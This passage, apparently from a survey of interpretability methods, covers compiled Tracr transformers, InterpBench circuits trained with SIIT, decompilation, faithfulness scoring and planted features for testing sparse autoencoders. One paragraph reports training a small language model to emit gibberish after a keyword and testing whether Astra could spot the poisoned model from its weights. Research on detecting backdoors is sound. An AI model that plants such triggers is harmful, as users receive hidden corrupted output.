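2. It works out which values each node can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. With inputs of up to three tokens, for instance, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr needs this list because it stores a categorical variable in one dimension per possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. A numerical variable needs only one dimension.
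3. It translates each node into a block of weights. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, which works as a lookup table for categories and as a piecewise linear approximation for numbers. A `select` becomes the matrix W_QK, and the matching `aggregate` becomes W_OV.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each one comes after everything it depends on. Tracr does this by rules of thumb, so the order is always correct but the model may have more layers than necessary.
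5. It gives each variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, meaning a set of dimensions that no other variable uses in any layer.
6. It merges blocks that share a layer, splits W_QK and W_OV into the smaller matrices that standard transformer code expects, and fixes the model's overall size.

A query in RASP can mark no positions, as the query 0 does in the first table, but the weights of a transformer's attention head always add up to 1. Tracr therefore puts a start token before every input, and a head attends to it when no position is marked. A marked position gets a score of 100, the start token 50 and an unmarked position 0. Softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score, so a marked position gets e⁵⁰ times the weight of the start token, which gets e⁵⁰ times the weight of an unmarked position.

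### One input, layer by layer

The compiled frac_prevs model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The model has four layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing and are there only because attention and MLP layers must alternate. On the input "x a c x", the relevant dimensions end up as follows.

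| Dimension | Written by | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:x | Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| is_x | First MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | Second attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the position of "c", the head gives a score of 100 to the first "x", "a" and "c", and 0 to the final "x". Those three positions each get a weight of one third. Their is_x values are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3.

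### What a method should find

With this model, an experimenter can work out the right answer for each type of method before running it. A circuit finder should return the first MLP layer and the second attention layer, and leave out the two layers that do nothing. It should also report that the attention head uses the positions to decide where to attend and is_x to decide what to copy. Including an idle layer is a false positive, and omitting the MLP layer is a miss.

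A miss can come from the intervention rather than the method. Many circuit finders rely on interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. Position 2 has the same encoding in every input, so swapping it changes nothing, and such a finder will wrongly conclude that the head doesn't need positions. Setting the position dimensions to zero would expose the error, because the head would then attend only to the start token and output 0 everywhere.

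A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a variable from a model's activations. A probe for "this token is x" should succeed at the input, before the model has computed is_x, because tokens:x carries the same information. The probe's success therefore doesn't show which of the two the model uses. After the first MLP layer, changing is_x affects the output, but changing tokens:x does not. A probe for frac_prevs can also mislead. Suppose each token is "x" with probability ½. At the third position, before the head has run, the best guess of the fraction is 2/3 if the current token is "x" and 1/3 otherwise. This guess accounts for a third of the fraction's variance. An experimenter who expected a score of zero there would wrongly conclude that the model had already begun to compute the fraction.

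The correct attribution depends on how removing a token is defined. At the last position of "x a c x", the output is 1/2. Replacing the first "x" with "a" lowers it to 1/4, and replacing "a" with "c" leaves it unchanged, but deleting "a" raises it to 2/3. The experimenter therefore has to choose a definition before scoring. Under any definition, a method is wrong if it credits the final "x" for the output at "c", because the head cannot attend to later positions.

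Compiled models can also reveal errors in an explanation of the algorithm. In frac_prevs, the head computes the average directly, so no dimension of the model ever holds a count. Someone might instead explain the model as counting the "x" tokens and dividing by the position, which is the wrong algorithm even though it gives the right output on every input.

In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) used Tracr to make this type of comparison systematically. He compiled two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b", one in a single step and the other in several. They agree at all 98 output positions across the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. Lžičař erased an intermediate variable from each model and recorded how the output changed. He then tested whether adjusting pairs of directions in the residual stream could reproduce that change on sequences not used for fitting.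 The pair the compiler had assigned to the variable reproduced it almost perfectly, while the other named pairs had relative errors of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs had errors of only 0.009 to 0.058, so a wide search that accepted small errors would sometimes have picked a wrong pair.

The test could not single out the right pair for variables at the final output, where all 500 random pairs did just as well. When Lžičař let each pair mix its two directions freely, the test also no longer singled out the right pair in three of the four intermediate cases. This resembles the problem with flexible alignment maps in the previous section, but here the compiler's record shows exactly when it occurs.

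### Squeezing the residual stream

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own dimensions. They seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. To produce superposition in a compiled model, Lindner and colleagues added a single matrix that compresses the residual stream whenever a layer writes to it and expands it again whenever a layer reads from it. They froze all the other weights and trained this matrix by gradient descent to preserve both the final output and each layer's output, so that the model would keep following the program.

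The residual stream for frac_prevs could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. With eight dimensions, the important variables (tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs) mostly kept separate directions, and the compression matrix dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need. The directions for the positions overlapped, but this does little harm because only one position is active at a time. The directions for tokens:x and is_x also partly overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, gave a different result because it keeps whatever varies most, whether or not the program uses it.

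The second program Lindner and colleagues compressed sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one and using that count as its new position. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiler had stored the new position as a category, with one dimension per value, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. Gradient descent had changed how the model represented a variable, even though only the compression weights were trained and departures from the program were penalized. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth. An experimenter who wants realistic weights therefore has to check the mechanism again after any training.

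### What the compiler leaves out

Compiled models differ from trained ones in other ways besides having many zero weights. Tracr's models lack layer normalization, which in most transformers rescales the vector at each position before it enters a layer. Each feature also lies along its own axis, so a person can often see what a model is doing by looking at the activations. A method might succeed on a compiled model because of this alignment and then fail on an ordinary network. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream, which mixes the axes without changing the algorithm. If a method succeeds on the original model but fails on the rotated one, it depended on each feature having its own axis.

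RASP itself restricts what anyone can plant. Its programs return definite answers, whereas a language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and many of the model's components only raise or lower some of these probabilities. A single compiled head also generally can't attend to every position that meets at least one of two conditions. If each condition adds 1 to the score, a position meeting both scores 2, and after Tracr's scaling it takes nearly all the attention from positions that meet only one. A programmer can avoid this by first combining the variables, but that requires many more dimensions. Someone must also be able to write the program, which is a harder limit because nobody can write one that does what a language model does.

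Researchers disagree about what it means when an interpretability method fails on a compiled model. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, hold that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's simpler ones. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious. Their caution seems right for methods that rely on the statistics of dense activations, but sparse weights don't seem to explain the failure of a method that only removes components and measures the effect.

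### Getting more programs

Writing RASP by hand is slow, so Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to write programs for 121 simple algorithms, aiming to supply enough compiled models for a benchmark. They accepted a program only if it ran without errors, gave the right output on 1,000 test inputs, passed Tracr's own validator, and compiled into a transformer that also gave the right outputs. GPT-4-turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 57 of 101 test tasks when given 20 examples and five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the main difficulty was the unfamiliar language. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs themselves. Most of the programs are short, although the longest uses 43 RASP functions and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists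 the collection among its RASP benchmarks and compiles programs of its own to test whether different networks share an interpretation.

Other compilers have loosened some of Tracr's restrictions. *ALTA* (2024) compiles programs into transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, so a program can repeat a step. It still has limited support for numerical computation and none for probabilistic outputs. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that current language models violate several of Tracr's assumptions, since they normalize their activations, lack constant terms in their MLP layers and encode positions differently. It describes a way to write exact circuits into a trained language model without further training, which places a known mechanism inside a more natural model. However, only the added circuit's mechanism is known, and the original model may have its own way of doing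 the same task.

By late 2026, language models could write weights without a compiler. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write small game-playing networks from scratch, number by number. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with Breakout, a game where a paddle keeps a ball in play. Three of Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report. To rule out memorized networks, the replication also had Astra write networks for mirrored and upside-down boards. These averaged 515, while the network for the ordinary board scored almost nothing on the altered boards.

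These networks look like compiled programs. In the Breakout network from the original report, only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Astra did much worse when there was no obvious program to write. Its networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same size. *WeightBench* (2026) likewise found that models could write working control policies from scratch but lacked the precision to repair existing networks without damaging them.

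Goworek and colleagues suggest that such networks could become test cases for interpretability, since the model describes what each unit should do before setting the weights. That description is less reliable than a compiler's record. A Breakout network by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 1, so its intended design is a poor guide to what its weights do. Researchers would have to check the description against the network before using it as an answer key.

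### From weights back to programs

Decompilation recovers a program from a network's weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr and trained a transformer to write each program when given its compiled weights. On 1,000 new models, the transformer reproduced the original program exactly in 26% of cases, and its program computed the same function as the original in 73%.

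The share of models whose algorithm the decompiler recovered is somewhere between 26% and 73%. Exact agreement is too strict a standard, because it counts harmless differences as failures. One program failed only because it would treat negative numbers differently from the original, in a step whose input was a count and so never negative. But agreement on outputs is too lenient for a claim about the algorithm, because different programs can give the same outputs. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% were exact duplicates. Thurnherr and Riesen did not expect their decompiler to work on ordinary networks, whose weights are dense and much less orderly.

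In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered short programs from some transformers trained in the normal way. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in a variant of RASP, with a separate variable for every path through the layers. This rewrite is exact if the network's layer normalization can be replaced by a linear operation. The program can be enormous, so they then remove every part that has little effect on the output and replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations where possible. They count a decompilation as successful if the short program matches the network's output on at least 90% of inputs.

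For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the full translation of a four-layer transformer had 16,201,616 lines, and that of a one-layer transformer had 56. Both were reduced to equivalent three-line programs. The program averages the tokens seen so far, which gives the share of each letter, and outputs the letter with the largest share. This is the same computation as frac_prevs, done for every letter at once. For sorting, however, the trained network used a different algorithm from the one Lindner and colleagues had compiled. It writes out the sorted list one number at a time, and at each step it attends to the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote.

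Decompilation worked mainly on networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. Networks for eight algorithmic tasks still worked on the longer strings, and the researchers could decompile all eight. Networks for three other tasks failed on the longer strings and could not be decompiled. On a second set of tasks, recognizing formal languages, the researchers decompiled 9 of the 14 networks that worked on longer strings and none of the three that failed.

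Huang and colleagues suggest that the method failed on networks that did not generalize because those networks probably contain no short program. That is plausible, but the method also failed on five networks that did generalize, so either it can miss short programs or some general solutions don't have one. These two explanations are hard to tell apart without a planted answer. A failure on a compiled model with a known short program would clearly be a failure of the method.

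*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead. Its Discrete Transformer gradually forces each attention head to copy a single value and each small MLP to work on a couple of numbers, so that standard tools can turn each part into a line of code. Different restrictions could produce a different program for the same function. The extracted code therefore shows what this network learned, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same task may have learned something else.

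General-purpose language models can now decompile networks that a language model has written. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two models, Astra itself and Claude Opus 5.5, and let them analyze the weights with Python but not run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also found that the network ignores the bricks. Their programs for the network that scored 1 were equally accurate and reproduced its mistakes.

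Trained networks were much harder to read, although the comparison isn't exact because Astra had no tools for those. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on games of their own choosing, including Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by staying still. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but thought the player caught moles by stepping on them. It had learned the layout of the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows, but not how the game works. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, describing one model's reading of weights as "local arithmetic plus priors".

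The same gap appeared with small language models. Goworek and colleagues trained one to produce gibberish after a certain keyword, then asked Astra to identify it from a pair of models by reading their weights. Astra was right in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training. When they came only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Astra did not find the keyword or work out what the poisoned model had learned to do in any run.

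## Training a transformer to follow a known circuit

An experimenter can train a network by gradient descent and penalize it whenever its internal steps depart from a chosen algorithm. The aim is to combine the known mechanism of a compiled transformer with the natural weights of a trained one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this, called Interchange Intervention Training (IIT).

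IIT involves two models. The high-level model H is the algorithm to plant, described as a graph of variables. The low-level model L is the transformer to train. A map Π assigns each variable V in H to the part of L that should carry it, such as one attention head. Let IntInv(M, b, s, V) be the output of a model M on a base input b when V has the value it would take on a source input s. The IIT loss is

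Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)) ),

summed over pairs of inputs. The trainer makes the same swap in both models and penalizes L if its output differs from H's.

Suppose H adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c, and Π assigns a + b to one head. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (10, 20, 30). After the swap, H returns 30 + 3 = 33. A transformer whose head held b + c instead would return 50 + 1 = 51. The IIT loss would penalize this transformer even though it would add correctly on every ordinary input.

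### What IIT leaves unchecked

Gupta and colleagues noticed that IIT never intervenes on components that the map leaves out. They illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of them in the circuit. Suppose the components compute 3x, x and 2 − x, and the network adds the results, so the total is always 3x + 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the swaps give the following outputs.

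| Component swapped | Network's output | Output it should give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| 3x (in the circuit) | 12 + 1 + 1 = 14 | 14 |
| x (outside) | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 5 |
| 2 − x (outside) | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 | 5 |

IIT makes only the swap in the second row, so this network passes perfectly. But it would be a poor test case, because if a circuit finder correctly reported all three components, the experimenter would count two of them as false positives.

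Strict IIT (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed, adds a strictness loss,

Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, W) ),

where W is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct output for the base input. Swapping W should change nothing, so the last two rows of the table would now incur a penalty. A third loss rewards ordinary accuracy without any swaps.

A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant. If it always outputs 2, swapping its activations between inputs has no effect, so the strictness loss is zero even though the network depends on that 2. Training also covers only inputs from the task's distribution, so a component that is inactive on those inputs may become active on others.

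### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a transformer compiled from a program with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. The trained transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained transformer.

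The remaining model performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had earlier traced a circuit for this task by hand in OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified version, in which one attention head detects the repeated name, another passes this information on, and a third raises the scores of all names except the repeated one.

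Most of the evaluation covers 16 main models. Gupta and colleagues trained each until it reached 100% on two measures, both computed on held-out inputs. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the transformer and the high-level model give the same output after the same swap. The second, a strict version, is how often the transformer's output stays the same after a swap outside the circuit. The other 69 compiled-program models came later, and many fall slightly short of 100%.

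### Whether the circuits took hold

Training directly optimized these two measures, so perfect accuracy on them leaves room for doubt. Gupta and colleagues therefore measured each component's effect, the share of cases in which swapping its activations made the output wrong. For numerical tasks, they counted an output as changed if it moved by at least 0.05. In 14 of the 16 main models, no component outside the circuit had an effect above 1%. The largest effect outside the circuit was 9%, in the model for frac_prevs, the program from the previous section that computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far. In comparison models trained with plain IIT, some components outside the circuit had large effects, so the strictness loss was necessary.

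Most components inside the circuits had effects near 100%, but in the model that returns its input unchanged, one component of the official circuit had no measurable effect. The scoring counts omitting this component as a miss, although the network hardly seems to use it.

The experimenters next tried mean ablation, which replaces a component's activations with their average over the dataset. When they ablated one component at a time, again only those in the circuit mattered much. When they ablated everything outside the circuit at once, accuracy stayed above 80% in 11 of the 16 models, but it fell to 53% in one and to zero in the frac_prevs model. The zero is partly due to the strict tolerance, since 84% of the outputs were within 0.25 of the original. But an error of 0.25 is large for frac_prevs, which only returns values between 0 and 1.

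Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many components together can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. Components outside the circuit may also contribute to the output, with effects that are too small to change an answer individually but add up. Training gave the 16 main models limited protection against this, because it swapped only one outside component at a time.

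Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, raise a related worry that two heads outside the circuit might both duplicate its work as backups, and a later layer might learn to ignore whichever head's output didn't match. They changed the training so that each component outside the circuit has a 50% chance of being swapped at every step, which often disturbs several at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 later models.

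### The doubt that zero ablation leaves

Setting components to zero gave the most troubling results. In eight of the 16 main models, zeroing at least one component outside the circuit changed some outputs. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half of the components outside the circuit had effects of 75% or more. In a spam detector, zeroing a component in the circuit changed no outputs, while zeroing one outside it changed 10% of them.

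Components outside the circuit that contribute a constant could explain much of this. If one always supplies the 2 in 3x + 2, swapping its output between inputs or replacing it with its average has no effect, but zeroing it makes every answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with large effects varied little from input to input, which fits this explanation, but they could not explain a few others. They acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because it is so unnatural.

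Whether a constant belongs in the circuit depends on the circuit's purpose. The circuit can omit the constant if it is meant to show how the output varies with the input, but a complete account of the computation has to include it, so a method's reporting the component that supplies it is not an error.

The planted circuits seem least reliable in the models that would be most informative to test. Anders reviewed the public models and judged that some tasks did not work as intended and others were pure memorization. The five he considered most robust are all among the eight in which zeroing components outside the circuit changed outputs. The cleanest results tend to come from simpler tasks, such as deciding whether each token's length is odd or even, which a single MLP layer can do with a lookup table.

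### Whether the weights look learned

For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of the compiled model and the SIIT model with that of a normally trained model. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. This is fairly weak evidence that the SIIT model is realistic, because shuffling all the weights in a network would destroy the computation but leave the distribution unchanged.

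A more relevant comparison is how the models behave under a circuit-finding method. The experimenters ran the method ACDC at many levels of strictness, replaced whatever it rejected with averages, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation between these accuracies and those of normally trained models averaged 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones. Plain IIT models reached 0.86, so the strictness loss may make models slightly less realistic, although Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim. ACDC also found circuits more accurately in compiled models than in SIIT models on most tasks, so a researcher who tested it only on compiled models would probably overestimate its accuracy.

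### Scores of five circuit finders

Gupta and colleagues then tested five methods on the 16 main models.

- Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on each connection with one from another input and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold.
- Node Subnetwork Probing learns a mask over the components by gradient descent, with a penalty for each component it keeps.
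- Edge Subnetwork Probing does the same for connections between components.
- Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, without actually making every replacement.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the original and replacement values, ten in this experiment.

Each method has a setting that controls the size of the circuit it returns. The experimenters varied this setting and computed each method's AUC, treating each connection as one item to classify. The table compares ACDC with the other methods, and its middle column gives the chance that ACDC's AUC on one randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's AUC on a second randomly chosen model. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

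| Compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Node Subnetwork Probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Edge Subnetwork Probing | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC's advantage over EAP and node Subnetwork Probing is clear. Its advantage over edge Subnetwork Probing is very small, and with ten pairs of methods to compare, a p-value of 0.03 could easily arise by chance. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the EAP-IG result that it is as good as ACDC, but with only 16 models, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Every method except EAP beat ACDC on the odd-or-even task.

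An earlier comparison, which used fewer tasks and circuits that people had found by hand, showed no significant difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. Errors in those circuits may have hidden a difference. Gupta and colleagues measured component effects for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The effects averaged 2.8% inside the circuit and 0.9% outside, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. The first MLP layer, which the circuit's discoverers had not studied, had an effect of 99.9%. If the reference circuit omits such an important component, a method that finds it will get a lower score.

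### Is the ranking an artefact of the planting?

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because they had trained the models to 100% on both intervention measures. They suggest that the small gradients hindered EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which depend on gradients, while ACDC measures the effect of each replacement directly.

For example, suppose a network chooses between two answers, and the correct one leads by 10 points, which gives it a probability of 0.99995. Replacing one activation then puts it 10 points behind. The error, measured as the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, rises from almost 0 to about 10. But at the starting point, the error rises by only about 0.000045 per point lost. EAP multiplies this initial rate by the full 20-point change and estimates the effect as 0.0009. Using the average rate at ten evenly spaced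 points along the way gives the correct effect of about 10, which may be why EAP-IG did so much better.

AUC depends only on how a method orders the connections, so small gradients don't lower it if they shrink all the estimates by the same factor. They can lower EAP's AUC only if they shrink some estimates much more than others, which could happen when the network is far more confident on some inputs than on others. EAP's poor result may therefore be partly an artefact of planting circuits in such confident networks, and EAP could do better on less confident ones.

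This explanation does not account for the whole ranking, because edge Subnetwork Probing also relies on gradients and scored almost as well as ACDC. ACDC significantly outperformed node Subnetwork Probing, but this may partly be because the scoring favors methods that select individual connections. The node version selects components, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as found whenever the method kept the components at both ends. Every unused connection between two used components therefore counted as a false positive.

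*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitLasso, a method that needs no gradients through the network. It records activations on ordinary inputs and predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that removes weak connections. On the 16 main models and the IOI model, Yin and colleagues counted the connections each method would have to add or remove to match the known circuit. The average was 3.16 for CircuitLasso, 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. If small gradients were making EAP much less accurate, CircuitLasso should have beaten it by more. However, this test scored a single circuit per model, whereas an AUC takes account of the full ordering.

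CircuitLasso was also about three times as fast as EAP-IG. The two methods work very differently, but they had exactly the same average error on 11 of the 16 main models. Most of the errors by all three methods were missed connections. The methods may fail to detect the same kinds of connection, but some of the missed connections may have little effect in the trained network, like the idle component in the model that returns its input unchanged. Checking the effect of each missed connection would help distinguish these explanations.

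### Testing the score instead of the method

The true circuits in ordinary language models are unknown, so researchers usually score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well the model's output is preserved when they replace everything outside the circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025 to compare methods on language models, scores the faithfulness of circuits across a range of sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a shared task based on this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were particularly successful. These results are informative about circuits only if better circuits get higher faithfulness scores.

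In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten of the later InterpBench models and on four tasks in ordinary language models. For each task, they made many circuits of equal size by swapping some parts of the known or previously published circuit for parts outside it. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts and how often it gave the full model's answer on another, always replacing activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts.

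Even when faithfulness used this same kind of replacement, it ranked the circuit with the worse answers higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench model. With zeros as the replacement values, the rate reached 70% in two models. In a model that swaps neighbouring items in a list, zero-based faithfulness ranked altered circuits above the planted one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuits matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the planted circuit did.

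Geng and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the circuit's own components. In 96 of 100 selected cases, they corrected the ranking by restoring a random subset of the original activations outside the circuit, trying up to 50 subsets per case. This fits the earlier observation about constants, since a circuit can depend on activations that carry no information about the input.

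The same problem affected circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge Subnetwork Probing. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, faithfulness ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the ordinary language models. Relying on the InterpBench figure would therefore have led a researcher to underestimate the error rate on ordinary models.

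A circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, though. On nine of the ten InterpBench models, the circuits found by EAP-IG matched the full model more often on average than the planted circuit did, and on the tenth both matched it every time. This doesn't necessarily mean that the planting failed, because Geng and colleagues compared circuits by their connections and kept every outgoing connection of each component in the planted circuit, including ones that may be useless, while EAP-IG could choose the same number of connections more freely. Still, the circuit with the best behavioural score may not be the planted one, and researchers can detect this only when they know the planted circuit.

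### From locations to explanations

An InterpBench answer key lists which heads and MLP layers belong to the circuit, but not how they work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions for 163 components in 84 of the circuits by tracing each component to the program variable it implements. Researchers can then score a language model's explanation of what a component does, as well as a method's list of components.

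Each InterpBench model performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers with several circuits that share MLP layers, using tasks such as removing repeated letters and checking whether brackets balance. A token at the start of each input tells the model which task to perform. Random strings of brackets almost never balance, so a model could reach about 99% accuracy on the bracket task by always answering no, and swapping activations between two badly unbalanced strings would rarely change the right answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore included balanced strings and strings that failed only one of the two conditions for balance.

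They hoped that sharing layers would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as many neurons in language models do, and that others could use the models to test sparse autoencoders. They did not get as far as checking for such neurons. Anders also pointed out that if a sparse autoencoder failed to find the expected features, either the autoencoder might be at fault or SIIT might not have planted the features as intended. Building the activations directly from chosen features avoids this ambiguity.

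## Planting features to test sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as a sparse sum of learned directions in two steps. Its encoder computes a list of non-negative numbers z, called latents. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a direction and adds up the results:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here σ sets most latents to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², with a penalty or a hard limit on how many latents are active. Researchers hope that each learned direction is one of the network's own features.

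The usual scores for an SAE are the number of active latents and the explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Neither measures whether the learned directions match the network's features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an SAE can bring the reconstruction error close to zero without recovering any true feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone also can't separate two features that always occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones, both on these measures and on how interpretable their latents seem.

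*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that without access to the true concepts, it is impossible to evaluate whether a sparse autoencoder has recovered them. Nobody has that access on a real network, so the autoencoder's directions cannot be checked directly.

### Making activations with known features

Researchers therefore make the activations themselves. They choose N directions d₁, …, d_N, each of length 1. For each data point, they pick a few features at random, draw a positive amount cᵢ for each, and add them up:

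x = Σ cᵢ dᵢ,

where cᵢ is zero for every feature they didn't pick. They train an SAE on these sums without giving it the directions, then compare what it learned with what they planted. One common score pairs each learned direction w_j with at most one planted direction, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) · Σ |w_j · dᵢ|, summed over the pairs,

where L is the number of latents. The abbreviation stands for "mean correlation coefficient", but the score is a mean cosine similarity, and 1 means perfect recovery.

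Suppose the planted features are "animal" (1, 0, 0), "dog" (0, 1, 0) and "red" (0, 0, 1), every amount is 1, and "dog" occurs only with "animal". A red dog is (1, 1, 1), and an SAE with the planted directions needs three latents to reconstruct it. Another SAE might learn (1, 0, 0), (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that its second latent means "dog, and therefore animal". It also reconstructs every data point exactly, but uses only two latents for the red dog. If the sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents, the penalty for the red dog is 1.41 + 1 = 2.41 with the wrong SAE and 3 with the right one, so training would favour the wrong directions. The cosines of the matched pairs are 1, 0.71 and 1, so the MCC is 0.90. Researchers call this error feature absorption, because the "dog" latent also represents "animal" and the "animal" latent no longer responds to dogs.

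The matching rule affects the score. Some researchers compare each planted direction with its nearest learned one, so one learned direction can count several times. If an SAE learned (0.71, 0.71, 0) and two copies of (0, 0, 1), nearest matching would give it 0.80 and one-to-one matching would give 0.57. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that recovery percentages depend on this choice.

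Trained SAEs may not reach the solution that the penalty favours. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on planted features that were nested, as "dog" is within "animal". None recovered all the features, and none merged the nested ones. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the learned directions had a median best cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the planted ones. The SAEs also used about ten times as many latents per data point as there were active features.

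### Good reconstruction without the features

SAEs come in several types, and planted features are a way to compare them.

| Type | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Pays a penalty on the sum of the latents |
| TopK | Keeps only the k largest latents for each input |
| BatchTopK | Keeps k latents per input on average over a batch |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold that each latent must exceed |
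| Matryoshka | Must also reconstruct the input from just its first few latents |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks its latents one at a time |

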